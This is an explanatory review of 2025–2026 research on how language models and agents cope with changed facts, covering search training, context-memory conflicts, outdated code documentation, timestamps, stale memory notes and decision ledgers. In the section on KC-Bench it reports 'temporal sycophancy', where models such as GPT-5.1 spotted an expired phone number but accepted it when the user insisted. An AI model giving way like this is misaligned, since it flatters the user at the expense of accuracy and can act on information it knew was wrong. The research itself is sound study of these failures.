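| Training | Accuracy, Qwen | Accuracy, Llama | Memory right when it didn't search, Qwen | Memory right when it didn't search, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory only | 23.1% | 29.6% | 23.1% | 29.6% |
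| Search-R1 | 38.1% | 40.7% | – | – |
| Penalty for each search | 33.2% | 36.2% | 36.1% | 41.4% |
| AdaSearch | 36.0% | 39.0% | 45.1% | 53.0% |

AdaSearch made 34% to 38% fewer searches than Search-R1 and lost only about two percentage points of accuracy, which is a good trade if searches are expensive. But the last two columns show that when these models answered from memory instead of searching, they were wrong about half the time. The true error rate is probably somewhat lower, because the marking accepted only exact matches with the answer key.

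A more basic problem for outdated knowledge is that Lin and colleagues count a search as needed when a model's memory disagrees with a fixed answer key, and their search tool is a copy of Wikipedia from 2018. Suppose a training question asks who runs a company, and the key names the chief executive in 2018. A model that remembers that person learns to answer without searching. A model that knows the successor is marked wrong, learns to search, and finds the 2018 name. Like relying on confidence, this training teaches a model to recognise what it never learned, and it could discourage searches for well-known facts that have since changed. Researchers could avoid this by using recent answer keys and a live search tool, so that a firmly remembered but outdated answer counts as a reason to search.

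*Search From the Start* (Ponkshe, Je and colleagues, 2026) introduces searching much earlier, during pretraining, when a model learns from ordinary text. A small model inserts search queries into the training documents where a lookup could help predict what comes next, typically just before a name, date or quantity. A program then fetches results for each query from a fixed collection of web pages and places them after the query. The model being trained learns to predict the original text and the queries, but not the search results. The researchers trained models of 360 million to 3.3 billion parameters this way and compared each with a model trained on plain text with about the same computing power.

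Part of their evaluation uses 500 FreshQA questions, grouped by how quickly the facts change, with answers as of 21 April 2026. These are the results for the largest models.

| Model | Never changes | Changes slowly | Changes fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain pretraining, no search | 23.9% | 8.3% | 4.5% |
| Search-native pretraining, with search | 42.6% | 24.4% | 13.6% |
| Plain pretraining, then fine-tuned to search | 39.9% | 19.4% | 8.3% |
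| Search-native pretraining, then fine-tuned to search | 39.9% | 21.7% | 9.8% |

The first two rows differ greatly, but only one of the models could search, so the comparison mostly shows that search helps. After both had the same fine-tuning with search examples, the differences were smaller than the margins of error. On other factual questions, search-native pretraining kept a modest advantage after fine-tuning, so it does seem to teach something, but the FreshQA results give little sign that it helps with changing facts in particular. All of these models are very small, and even with search the best got only about one in seven fast-changing facts right.

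The evaluation also doesn't test the decision to search, because the researchers forced the first search by inserting the marker that opens a query. That decision could be the most useful part of the method for agents, since the annotating model places queries where a specific fact is about to appear, whether or not the text mentions time. A model that had learned to do this might search just before it wrote a version number or a commissioner's name, even if nobody had said "latest". To find out, researchers would have to let the model choose when to search and give it tasks whose wording doesn't hint that the facts have changed.

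## Experiments in which the current fact is supplied

An assistant that searches can still give an outdated answer. Most of the errors in Kale's audit came after a search, and Copilot named Francis as pope in an answer that cited a page with the date of his death. To find out why, researchers have supplied the current fact themselves, which rules out a missed search as the cause, and recorded what the model did.

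These cases are context-memory conflicts, in which text in the prompt contradicts the model's parametric knowledge. A language model's design doesn't guarantee that its answer will follow the text, because the prompt and the weights together determine the score of each possible next token. Suppose a model is asked who runs PayPal and is given a page that names Enrique Lores, chief executive since 1 March 2026. The page raises the score of "Lores", but the weights still favour his predecessor, Alex Chriss, whom the training text named many times. The answer depends on which name scores higher, so it can change with the wording of the question or with a mention of Chriss further down the page.

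### Reading snippets and reading pages

In *Retrieved but Not Read*, Walters, Chen and Toni (2026) built a test from 225 facts that changed after 16 February 2026, the latest training cutoff reported for any model they tested. The facts include new clauses in American drug labels, quarterly revenues, athletes' transfers, deaths and changes of senior company officers. Each fact has an outdated value and a current one, so the researchers could distinguish outdated answers from other wrong answers.

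The first test used GPT-5.6 Luna, the lightest of OpenAI's three GPT-5.6 models, with OpenAI's web search. One prompt gave the date as 8 August 2026 and asked whether the statement "Alex Chriss is the CEO of PayPal" was accurate. Luna ran one search, received 18 results, opened none and answered yes, citing an outdated article on PayPal's website. The search query may have contributed to the mistake, because it included Chriss's name and covered only PayPal's site, so it was likely to bring up pages about him.

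Luna searched in all 1,747 runs on changed facts where it had a search tool, so its errors in those runs did not come from failing to search. In 53.6% of them, it opened no page and answered from snippets, the few lines of text that a search engine shows with each result.

Live search results vary from one run to the next, so the researchers then used saved results for 223 of the facts. They saved ten results for each fact and returned the same ten whatever the model searched for. Every list included a page with the current fact, because they added one where the search engine had missed it. They ran seven configurations this way: Luna, four other models, and Google's Gemma 4 31B both with and without step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy on plain questions was 86% to 95%, excluding questions that a model declined. The table shows how the failures varied with what the model had read.

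| What the model read | Stale answers | Answers contradicted by the page they cited |
|---|---|---|
| Snippets only | 6.4% (87 of 1,366) | 6.4% (62 of 962) |
| Opened a page but didn't cite it | 1.7% (17 of 990) | 1.6% (11 of 683) |
| Opened a page and cited it | 1.3% (8 of 632) | 2.3% (29 of 1,258) |

Each model chose whether to open a page, so the rows differ in more than what the models read. Qwen3-8B, a small model, opened no page in 76% of its runs, while the much larger gpt-oss-120b opened none in 2.6%. The top row therefore contains more answers from a weaker model. Sports answers also account for much of that row's stale rate. Among the models other than Luna, 53 of 262 sports answers from snippets were stale, compared with 1 of 48 when the model cited a page it had opened. Without those sports answers, the rates in the top and bottom rows would be about 3.1% and 1.2%.

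Models that read more pages didn't always give better answers. Gemma without reasoning relied on snippets in 65% of its runs, yet it got 92% of the plain questions right, as did gpt-oss-120b. When the prompt contained a claim to check, like the one about Chriss, Gemma got 77% right and gpt-oss-120b got 93%. Snippets may be enough for a plain question but less reliable when the prompt already contains an old answer, although the two models differ in many other ways.

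The snippets help explain why sport was so difficult. Walters and colleagues excluded the pages they had inserted and checked how often a fact's list had at least one snippet containing the current value, and how often it had one containing the old value.

| Kind of fact | Current value in a snippet | Old value in a snippet |
|---|---|---|
| Athletes' clubs | 72% | 70% |
| Deaths | 91% | 53% |
| Senior company officers | 69% | 62% |
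| Company finances | 90% | 44% |
| Chemical classifications | 50% | 13% |
| Drug labels | 8% | 0% |

For clubs and company officers, the old value appeared nearly as often as the new one. A model that read only the snippets often had to choose between two names, and its training made it more likely to pick the old one. For drug labels, the new clause was usually deep inside a long document, so a model that didn't open the document had little chance of finding the change.

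When the prompt asked for a source, the cited page contradicted the model's answer in 27 of 33 citations for stale answers and 6 of 694 for current ones. A program that compared each answer with its cited page could therefore stop an agent from acting on most of these stale answers. It probably wouldn't have caught the PayPal error, because the cited article was also out of date.

### Giving the model the page

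In a smaller experiment, the researchers controlled what the models read. They presented 50 claims that named an athlete's former club, each with no evidence, with the usual search tool, or with the athlete's current Wikipedia page already in the prompt. The table shows how often three models accepted the outdated claim. The totals vary because some replies were empty.

| Model | No evidence | Search tool | Page in the prompt |
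|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B, no reasoning | 25 of 50 | 14 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 5 of 30 | 11 of 47 | 1 of 50 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1 of 50 | 16 of 49 | 8 of 49 |

Gemma hadn't opened a page in any of its 14 failures with the search tool, and it made no mistakes when the page was in the prompt. This is better evidence for the value of reading the page than the comparison by reading depth, because the models were judging the same claims. It still doesn't isolate the effect of reading, since the prompt with the page also lacked the snippets that named the old club.

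Agents often start from a document written months ago. Walters and colleagues imitated this with short fact sheets about a person, a drug or an athlete, in which one line was out of date. When the prompt asked whether the sheet was accurate, models missed that line in between 2% (GLM-5.3-Flash) and 33% (Qwen3-8B) of runs. When the prompt asked only for sources for the information, gpt-oss-120b failed to flag the line in 29 of 44 runs (66%), compared with 17% when asked to check the sheet. Luna's rate rose from 5% to 12%, though Qwen3-8B's fell slightly. The request for sources is closer to ordinary agent work, because a user who hands an agent an old customer file usually wants a letter or an invoice and may not think to ask for a check.

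The order of the prompt could also matter, because an agent receives its question first and the pages it opens come after it. To test this, the researchers reran 157 failed fact-sheet checks, repeating the whole prompt after each opened page. This corrected 41 of them, or 26%. The rates ranged from 1 in 22 for Gemma without reasoning to 4 in 7 for Gemma with reasoning.

A developer could easily add prompt repetition to an agent's harness, but the size of the benefit is uncertain. The researchers reran only the failures, so they couldn't tell whether repeating the prompt would make some correct answers wrong. They also don't report rerunning the failures without the repetition, which would show how many were corrected by chance.

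### The old answer inside the network

To study the remaining failures, Walters and colleagues tracked the competing answers through the layers of three of the models. A language model processes text in a series of layers and normally converts only the last layer's output into scores for the next token. The logit lens applies that conversion to earlier layers, which gives a rough picture of which answer is ahead at each stage. The researchers also used a newer variant, the Jacobian lens.

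The prompts were about players who had changed clubs. For the footballer Anthony Gordon, the prompt began with a fact sheet that listed him at Newcastle United. One version then added his current Wikipedia page, which listed him at Barcelona. Both versions ended with "Anthony Gordon plays for", and the researchers compared the model's scores for the two clubs at the point where it would write the answer.

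When Qwen3-8B answered correctly, the new club moved ahead of the old one in the upper layers and stayed ahead. When it failed, the new club was ahead at first, but the old club overtook it in the last few layers. The same late reversal occurred in gpt-oss-20b. In Gemma's failures, the old club rose first and stayed ahead.

The page had some effect even when the model failed. In Qwen3-8B's failures, the page raised the new club's logit-lens score by 3.4 on average and lowered the old club's by 2.4, compared with 9.5 and 7.4 when the model succeeded.

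These measurements don't establish that the last layers cause the failure. To test that, researchers would have to change the activations in those layers and see whether the answer changed, which Walters and colleagues acknowledge they didn't do. The measurements are also approximate, because in roughly a third to a half of the replies, the tokens they tracked didn't include the one the model wrote.

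The fact sheet in the prompt also named the old club, so a model that had learned nothing about Gordon could still answer "Newcastle United". The experiment may therefore show a conflict between two pieces of text in the prompt as much as a conflict between the prompt and the model's memory. An agent faces the same problem when its prompt contains old notes.

### Documentation for changed functions

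Code provides a stricter test because researchers can run it. In *When LLMs Lag Behind*, Ashik, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 270 changes from the release notes of popular Python libraries. All came from releases after December 2023, and all eleven models in the study had earlier cutoffs. The libraries had deprecated or removed a function in 45 cases, modified one in 128, and added one in 97.

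The researchers asked each model for a short program that used the updated function, then ran the program on the release that introduced the change. One prompt contained only a brief notice, for example that SciPy had removed `scipy.histogram` and that programmers should use `numpy.histogram` instead. Another added the function's full documentation. In a third, the researchers also asked the model to reason step by step, then check its code for old functions and invented arguments before giving a final version.

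| Prompt | Programs that used the update | Of those, programs that ran | All programs that used it and ran |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short notice | 74.6% | 42.55% | 34% |
| Notice and documentation | 92.9% | 66.36% | 58% |
| The same, with reasoning and self-review | about 95% | 73.9% | 67% |

The paper's main figures, 42.55% and 66.36%, exclude programs that ignored the update. Those programs count as failures in the last column, which is based on the paper's own tallies. The 11.33% gain the paper reports from reasoning and self-review is a relative increase. In the third column, the gain is about 7.5 percentage points, most of it from self-review.

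Documentation didn't help every model. GPT-4o mini's programs for modified functions ran 78% of the time with the short notice and 70% with the documentation. Modified functions were the hardest overall, and Ashik and colleagues suggest that a small change to a familiar function conflicts more strongly with what the model has learned. Even with self-review, the models ignored the update in 195 programs. In 42% of these they disregarded the new specification entirely, in 16% they used only the old function, and in 12% they mixed old and new. Another 781 programs used the update but failed to run. Wrong parameters caused 27% of those failures and false assumptions about the function's behaviour caused 16%, but 48% were unrelated to the update, mostly syntax errors and other ordinary mistakes.

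Ashik and colleagues conclude that models fall back on memorised patterns, but from their counts this seems to be only part of the explanation. The two categories that name an old function account for about 56 of the 976 failed programs. Some omissions and wrong parameters probably also come from memorised patterns, but nobody has separated these from the rest. The 97 new functions had no earlier version to memorise. The study also lacks a comparison with unchanged functions, which would show how often these models write code that doesn't run even when nothing has changed.

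Not every failure would matter to a user, either. When the researchers asked GPT-4o mini for a program using the new function `numpy.unique_values`, it wrote this instead:

```python
unique_values = np.unique(array)
```

The model used the new function's name as a variable name and called the older function, `np.unique`. That counts as ignoring the update, but `np.unique` still works in the new release and gives the right result here.

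The models are old, and several are very small, so the 66% figure is a poor guide to current agents. With newer models, documentation improved scores by 10 to 20 points in Cipollone and colleagues' study and also helped in GitChameleon 2.0. But the three studies set different tasks, so comparing them can't show whether newer models follow documentation more faithfully.

### When models follow the text

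How well a model has learned a fact affects how readily it accepts a correction. In *That's Deprecated!*, Bae, Churchwell and colleagues (2025) gave small Llama 3 models statements that contradicted their earlier answers. The 8-billion-parameter model accepted the wrong capital for a country less than 1% of the time, but accepted the wrong winner of an Olympic event 77% of the time.

They ran a similar test with code. After the 8-billion-parameter model solved a programming problem, they told it that Python had removed a function it had used and asked for the program again. It still used that function about 83% of the time. When they also named a replacement, the model used only the old function in 52% of programs, only the new one in 26% and both in 14%. This somewhat supports Mastykarz's advice to supply the exact new command, though most of the programs still contained the old function.

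The corrections were all invented, however. The capitals hadn't moved and Python hadn't removed the functions, so a model that relied on its memory was right about the world. The results still show that a brief notice may have little effect on something a small model knows well, and the same problem would arise with a real change to a familiar function.

Much newer models readily accepted false corrections in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher. Jeripity Venkata put a sentence with a wrong answer before each of 450 questions about matters such as who directed a film. In another condition, the model first answered the question and saw the contrary sentence only in the next turn. The table shows how often each model adopted the wrong answer. The last column comes from a separate test with 100 questions, in which the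 prompt included a warning that the document might contain errors and an instruction that the model use its own knowledge.

| Model | Well-known fact, sentence first | Well-known fact, after the model's own answer | Obscure fact, after the model's own answer | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.7% | 71.7% | 95.3% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.7% | 71.0% | 94.6% | 6.1% |
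| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.3% | 94.5% | 96.0% | 11.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 72.0% | 53.8% | 84.6% | 50.6% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 94.0% | 43.4% | 64.4% | 70.8% |

The second column matters most for agents, because an agent that writes "PayPal's chief executive is Alex Chriss" in its plan and then looks up the company has already given an answer. In this experiment, answering first made four of the five models noticeably less likely to change a well-known answer. An agent could instead leave the name blank in its plan until it has read a page, although Jeripity Venkata didn't test agents or plans. The results for obscure facts are harder to interpret, because the models initially answered only 40% to 62% of all the questions correctly, and many of their first answers must have been guesses.

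The instruction had the largest effect. When the prompt told the models to use only the document, all five adopted the false answer every time. *Task Matters* (Sun, Bai and Dredze, 2025) also found that the task makes a large difference, but in its tests an instruction was less effective at making a model rely on its memory. When GPT-5.2 had to answer from its own knowledge with a passage in the prompt, it got 89.2% right if the passage agreed with that knowledge, 71.8% if the passage contradicted it implausibly and 33.7% if the contradiction was plausible.

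The two studies used different models and instructions, but differences in the documents may explain much of the contrast. Jeripity Venkata used single false sentences, some of them absurd, such as one naming an ancient Assyrian king as the father of an American senator. Sun and colleagues took plausible passages from questions for which real sources supported more than one answer. An outdated web page is more like those passages, because it was accurate when written and contains nothing absurd.

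Sun and colleagues also found that models relied on a passage more when it was repeated, and that when they still made errors, they tended to give the answer that appeared more often in the prompt. This could help an agent if several pages give the current fact, but it could also do harm if the search results repeat the old fact more often than the new one.

An up-to-date page can contain both the current answer and an outdated one. A company's page may mention its former chief executive, and a footballer's page lists former clubs. *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents* (2024) reports that the answer a model remembered appeared on 23% to 33% of the source web pages, depending on the model. According to Sun and colleagues, the same research found that models were more likely to keep a wrong answer when it appeared anywhere in the text.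 A current page that includes the history of a post can therefore make an old answer more likely.

### Outdated pages and correct memories

A model can also abandon a correct answer because of a bad search result. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022) measured this with an early GPT-3 model. Retrieval corrected a wrong answer on 17% of the questions but made a correct answer wrong on 10%. The top document contained the right answer in 88% of the cases where retrieval corrected an error and only 14% of the cases where it introduced one, so poor search results probably caused much of the harm.

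In the tests with athletes' clubs, Qwen3-8B accepted 1 of 50 outdated claims when it had no evidence, but 16 of 49 when it could search. It probably hadn't learned the new clubs, and without evidence it may simply have rejected most claims or declined to verify them. Search still made it more likely to accept an old club, even though the search results always included a page naming the current one.

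Ouyang, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *HoH*, studied outdated pages on a larger scale. They compared monthly copies of Wikipedia from 2024 to find facts that had changed, and built a search engine that held both the old and the new versions of each article. Three open-weight models with 7 to 70 billion parameters answered 10,000 questions. A correct answer scored 1, an admission of uncertainty 0 and a wrong or misleading answer −1. When the prompt contained an outdated passage beside the current one, performance fell by at least 20%. The models scored lower with only an outdated passage than with no relevant passage, because they tended to answer confidently from the old text but to admit uncertainty without it.

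The prompts included the current date, each document's last-modified date, and an instruction to prefer the most recent information. These precautions didn't prevent the damage, though the models were from 2024 and current ones may use dates better. A developer could also remove older pages before they reach the prompt. This would work for prices, but it could discard the right answer to a question about a commissioner who took office six years ago and still holds the post.

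## Agents whose information ages while they work

In the experiments with supplied pages, models answered moments after receiving the current fact, but agents often act much later. The physiotherapy practice's agent might look up the price of a text message on Monday, ask the manager to approve its budget, and get the reply on Thursday, a day after the provider raised the price.

What an agent learned in training ages from the training cutoff, and what it observes while working ages from the moment it observes it. Observations usually have less time to become outdated, but when they do, the agent has good reason to trust the outdated facts because it has just checked them.

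### Order without duration

A language model receives a conversation as a sequence of tokens with information about their positions. *ChronoState* (Siavoshian, Ramadan and colleagues, 2026) points out that the order of tokens doesn't show how much time has passed. A request sent on Monday and a manager's approval on Thursday are neighbouring messages, and without timestamps the transcript would look the same if the manager had replied within a minute.

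A model can't reliably work out the time from the amount of work it has done. In *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (2026), models estimated in advance that agent tasks would take them 5 to 10 times longer than they did. The harness has to supply the time, for example by putting a timestamp at the start of each message.

### Whether to look again

Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*, tested whether timestamps are enough. They wrote sample conversations for 76 situations, such as looking up baggage rules, hotel rooms or stock prices, and had GPT-4o generate more. In each conversation, the agent calls a tool for the user, who later asks a question that the earlier result could answer if it were still current. Filtering with GPT-4.1 and by hand left 1,864 conversations.

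Each conversation had three versions, which differed only in the wait before the last question. The table shows the average waits.

| How fast the information changes | Short wait | Medium wait | Long wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slowly, such as baggage rules | 3 minutes | 3 days | 3 months |
| Moderately, such as hotel rooms | 3 minutes | 3 hours | 3 days |
| Fast, such as stock prices | 3 seconds | 3 minutes | 3 hours |

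At least five people, a mix of students and paid crowd workers, judged whether the agent should answer directly or call the tool again. The researchers kept the 3,016 of 5,592 versions on which the judges clearly agreed. The paper reports that the judges wanted a new call in 1,112 of these and a direct answer in 1,904, but it reverses its scoring scale at this point, so the two counts may be swapped.

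The main score averages how often a model called the tool when people wanted a call and how often it answered directly when they didn't. A model that always or never calls the tool scores 50%. Without timestamps, the three versions of a conversation were identical, so models had little chance of doing well, and the best of 18 scored just over 55%. With timestamps, no model scored above 65%.

Without timestamps, Ministral 8B and Llama 3.2 3B called the tool almost every time, even for information that was unlikely to have changed. OpenAI's and Alibaba's models mostly reused the old result, even when it was probably out of date. With timestamps, most models made more calls both where people wanted them and where they didn't, though they should have made fewer in the second case.

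Models also called tools more often in longer conversations, even when the waits were similar. Cheng and colleagues suggest that models treat the number of turns as a sign of how old the information is. Turn count would be a poor guide for an agent that takes a hundred turns in ten minutes and then waits three days for a reply.

Stating the elapsed time outright, as in "2 minutes passed", improved scores by no more than 4 points, so calculating it doesn't seem to have been the main difficulty. A general reminder to consider the time had little effect. Detailed rules with examples helped OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini considerably, but few other models. Step-by-step reasoning barely helped the Qwen3 models, whose reasoning included a timestamp in fewer than 4% of cases.

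The comparison with people is somewhat unfair to the models. The judges saw all three versions of a conversation together, which made the difference in waiting time easy to notice, while a model saw one version at a time. The researchers also rejected surveys in which someone repeatedly wanted a new tool call after a short wait but not after a longer one. The conversations are invented and involve no real hotel rooms or stock prices, so the scores measure agreement with human preferences.

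Preference training helped more than prompting. Cheng and colleagues used direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of responses to the same prompt and makes the preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one. In each pair, one response called the tool and the other answered directly. The more strongly the judges had favoured one response, the wider the gap the training required between the two.

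All five models they trained this way improved greatly on 26 situations that weren't in the training data. The models had 3 to 8 billion parameters, and the researchers didn't train any larger ones. They call the gains "massive" but show them in a chart without giving the figures. The models are unlikely to have simply memorised the answers, since the test situations were new. However, the training and test conversations used the same few ranges of waiting times, so the models may partly have learned which waits usually called for a new lookup.

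### Acting as if a date were still to come

In *Can Agents Keep Up with Time?*, Su, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a simpler judgement. In one example, a user books a health check for 6 May, and the agent keeps notes about fasting and which documents to bring. The user returns to the conversation on 5 June and asks how to plan the evening. The appointment has passed, and the notes don't show whether the user attended.

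The researchers wrote similar episodes in Chinese about visa interviews, thesis defences and other events, and gave five models a clock tool. The four models that showed their reasoning called the clock in 157 of the 168 cases where the prompt didn't include the date. The researchers then examined 346 answers that were given after the event, when the model had the current date. In 342 of them, the model's reasoning correctly identified the event's date as past, but 116 of those 342 answers still treated the event as upcoming.

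Nearly all of these mistakes came from DeepSeek-V4-Flash (58) and Qwen3.5-397B (53). DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash made none, so newer models may be less prone to them. The test may also have encouraged the error, because the agent was asked to draw on what it already knew, and its notes included an earlier plan to rest "tonight". Cheng and colleagues observed a similar mismatch in small Qwen3 models, which sometimes concluded they could answer directly but called the tool anyway.

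Putting the current date in the prompt reduced the number of answers that treated the event as upcoming from 71 to 28 out of 118. When the harness compared the two dates itself and told the model that the event's date had passed, the number fell from 73 to 0 out of 123. However, about half of the answers in this last condition contained wording associated with a completed event, some of it hedged. An agent that assumes the user attended because the date has passed still holds an unsupported belief.

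Spelling out the time helped far more here than in Cheng and colleagues' tests, probably because the two tasks require different judgements. Once the agent knows that an appointment has passed, it has no reason to give advice about fasting. An agent that knows a trail report is three days old still can't tell from that alone whether the trail is open, because that depends on how quickly conditions change. A harness can compare two dates, but to judge the report it also needs an expiry time for that kind of information, which someone has to choose.

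A model can learn to apply an expiry time given in its prompt. Siavoshian and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on tasks such as deciding whether to refresh a stored result. The model chose the right action 98.9% of the time when the prompt included timestamps. The researchers still recommend ordinary code for simple expiry checks because it is more transparent and reliable.

### Memories that a later event undermines

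An agent that helps the same person for months usually stores notes between sessions. Some of these notes expire because of an event rather than a date. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who mentions cycling to work every day and, months later, reports a broken leg. The second message doesn't mention cycling, but an agent planning next week's commute should no longer suggest the bicycle.

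Chao and colleagues call this an implicit conflict. In the simpler kind, both messages concern the same fact, as when a user who lived in Seattle sets up utilities for a new apartment in Portland. In the other kind, a change in one fact affects another, as the broken leg affects the commute. The researchers built 400 such conflicts into conversation histories of up to 150,000 tokens, filled mostly with unrelated sessions, and asked three questions about each. For the cyclist, the questions were:

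| Question | What the agent must do |
|---|---|
| Does the user still commute by bicycle? | Recognise that the old note no longer holds |
| Since the user rides every day, can you create a maintenance plan? | Reject the outdated assumption |
| Can you suggest a commute plan for this week? | Apply the new information without a prompt to do so |

The results below average the two kinds of conflict. LightMem and CUPMEM are memory systems, and both use GPT-4o mini as their underlying model.

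| System | Recognises the change | Rejects the assumption | Applies the change | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.5% | 22.0% | 63.0% | 55.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 59.0% | 3.8% | 31.0% | 31.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.0% | 2.0% | 23.0% | 15.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 19.8% | 0.0% | 6.3% | 8.7% |
| LightMem | 37.0% | 0.8% | 15.5% | 17.8% |
| CUPMEM | 90.0% | 76.5% | 37.5% | 68.0% |

Models did worst when the question assumed that the old fact still held. They had similar trouble when Walters and colleagues gave them outdated claims to check. Models also found it harder to recognise a change when it affected a different fact indirectly. Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised 92% of direct changes and 69% of indirect ones.

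Retrieval failures explain only part of this. For the first two questions, LightMem retrieved the newer message 77.5% of the time. When it did, it still answered the first question wrong 56% of the time and the second 99% of the time. The problem began when it stored the new message. It brought up the old note for comparison in 60.5% of cases, but classified only 3.3% of these notes as needing an update. The old and new notes then remained in memory together, with nothing to indicate which was current.

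Chao and colleagues built CUPMEM to settle such conflicts when new information arrives. It searches for notes that the change might affect, including notes on other subjects, then keeps each one, replaces it, or marks it stale or unknown. When it answers a question, it treats only the active notes as current.

CUPMEM raised GPT-4o mini's overall score from 8.7% to 68.0%, but most of the improvement came on the first two questions. On the third, GPT-4o mini with CUPMEM did much worse than Gemini 3.1 Pro without a special memory system. The third question is the closest to ordinary agent work, because users rarely ask whether an old note is still true.

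Some of the test's answers are debatable. In one example, a user who has got used to life in Portland later mentions finding a bark scorpion in a boot, driven indoors by relentless dry heat. The test treats this as a sign that the user no longer lives in Portland, but a trip to Arizona would explain the scorpion just as well. An agent that changed the user's address on this evidence could easily introduce an error. It would probably be better to mark the address as uncertain and ask the user. Experts reviewed every scenario, but if many depend on inferences like this one, the scores understate how sensibly the models behave.

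### Changes in the middle of a task

An agent's surroundings can also change between actions. *STT-Arena* (2026) tests agents in simulated environments that change partway through a task. A common failure was to keep following the original plan, repeatedly calling the same tools with nearly the same arguments. In one case, the agent kept trying a route that was no longer passable. In another, it mistook a new regulatory restriction for a technical fault and attempted the wrong repair.

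*ScrambleToolBench* (2026) measures how often agents call commands that have stopped working during a task. The average ranged from 0.93 such calls per task for Gemini 3.5 Flash to 3.67 for Qwen 3.6 27B, with Claude Sonnet 5 at 2.33. An agent may need one failed call to discover a change, so repeated attempts are more worrying than the first. Giving agents a memory reduced Qwen's average to 2.05 but raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 2.38 to 2.76, possibly because the memory preserved some of the old commands.

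One remedy is to have the agent look at its surroundings again. *When Harnesses Lose the Signal* (2026) tested this on 65 tasks in which agents had received outdated observations for two steps. Refreshing their information four actions later raised the success rate by 13.9 percentage points. A refresh with its content removed raised it by 10.8 points, a difference well within the margin of error. The interruption itself may therefore account for much of the improvement, perhaps because it leads the agent to check for itself, but 65 tasks are too few to rule out a benefit from the fresh content.

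Users can also supply the outdated information. *KC-Bench* (Lyu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 74 personal-assistant tasks. In each task, the records contained both an expired and a current entry for the same contact, and a simulated user asked for the expired one. The agents had instructions to reconcile the records before contacting anyone. After human checking, success rates ranged from 23% for gpt-oss-120b to 80% for Gemini 3 Flash.

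In one task, the database marked a phone number as "Not in Use". Some models, including GPT-5.1, first identified the number as expired but accepted it when the user insisted. Lyu and colleagues call this temporal sycophancy, but they don't report how often it occurred. Real users sometimes know more than the database, so an agent shouldn't always overrule them, but it could ask whether the number is back in use before sending anything.

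### Matching later news to earlier decisions

All these remedies depend on the agent rechecking its information at the right moment. *Fresh at Decision, Stale at Action* (Merimi, Bakkali and Sakat, 2026) proposes recording, when a decision is made, what would make it wrong. A program can then compare incoming news with that record and alert the agent only when something matches.

Checking a fact before a decision can't remove the risk that it changes before the user acts. Suppose the fact has a constant hazard rate λ, the agent last verified it a time *a* before deciding, and the user acts a time *b* after the decision. The chance that the fact still holds when the user acts is e^(−λ(*a* + *b*)). Checking at the moment of decision makes *a* zero, which raises the chance to its maximum of e^(−λ*b*). With a hypothetical hazard rate of 2% a day and a three-day wait, that maximum is about 94%.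 Only information that arrives after the decision can reduce the remaining risk, whether the agent checks again at intervals or receives updates as they appear.

In one of their fictional examples, a user asks an assistant at 13:05 for the best-rated restaurant within a 20-minute walk, for dinner at 20:30 that evening. The assistant chooses Lovage Corner, in the Bellhaven district, over the lower-rated Red Bistro. It stores the choice in what the researchers call a decision ledger, along with the dinner time and a 19:00 deadline for changing the plan.

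The ledger also holds twelve background facts, including that the Gorran substation supplies Bellhaven with electricity and that local people call the district Chime Green. Most of the others, such as which substation powers the tram line, are irrelevant to someone walking to dinner. A model uses these facts to write three to eight watch conditions, each describing an event that would stop the dinner. The conditions have to cover everything the dinner depends on and nothing else, so they should include a power failure at the Gorran substation but not a tram strike.

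At 18:40, the grid operator announces emergency work at the Gorran substation from 19:50 until after midnight. The notice mentions neither the restaurant nor Bellhaven. A program uses a standard keyword-ranking formula to compare each notice with the open decisions and their watch conditions, then sends the notice to the three decisions that match best. Eight of the 30 notices published before the deadline reach the dinner decision, including the one about the substation. At 19:00, a model reads those eight and reconsiders the decision. All three models tested switched to Red Bistro.

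Without the watch conditions, the program compared notices only with the user's request and the facts about the restaurant. It delivered six notices but missed the one about the substation. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3-235B kept Lovage Corner. Ministral 8B switched because of other news and was right by luck.

Merimi and colleagues tested 128 such decisions about dinners, rail journeys, hikes and shop pickups, half of which the agent should have changed. The table's second column shows how many of the notices that should have changed a decision reached that decision. The third shows how many of a possible 96 misleading notices matched something irrelevant in the background facts.

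| What the program matched notices against | Important notices delivered | Misleading notices delivered | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Qwen3-235B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no later news) | – | 0 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| The option's name | 25% | 0 | 62.5% | 57.0% | 52.3% |
| Request and facts about the option | 62% | 17 | 78.9% | 60.2% | 55.5% |
| The same, with all background facts | 100% | 89 | 93.0% | 61.7% | 54.7% |
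| The same, with watch conditions instead | 92% | 20 | 91.4% | 64.1% | 61.7% |
| Nothing (all news delivered) | 100% | 96 | 91.4% | 56.2% | 56.2% |

The result in the first row follows from the test's design, because half of the decisions needed changing and an agent that receives no news never changes any. It doesn't measure how often real decisions go out of date.

Watch conditions clearly did better than matching the request alone. For Claude, though, they did no better than delivering all the news, and slightly worse than using every background fact. Their advantage for Claude is that it has less to read. This advantage would grow outside the test, because a model can read in full the roughly 79 notices in an average decision's window, but an agent that follows real news would face far more. For the two weaker models, watch conditions were the most accurate method in the table because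 they let through fewer misleading notices.

Those models had particular trouble with timing. When they received only notices related to their decision, Qwen3-235B and Ministral 8B abandoned every plan whose disruption had ended before the activity began, while Claude kept them all. In a separate test, a rule that removed notices about disruptions starting after the activity raised Qwen3-235B's score from 85.3% to 92.0%, although the sample was too small to rule out chance. As in the study by Su and colleagues, comparing the times in code seems safer than leaving the comparison to a weaker model.

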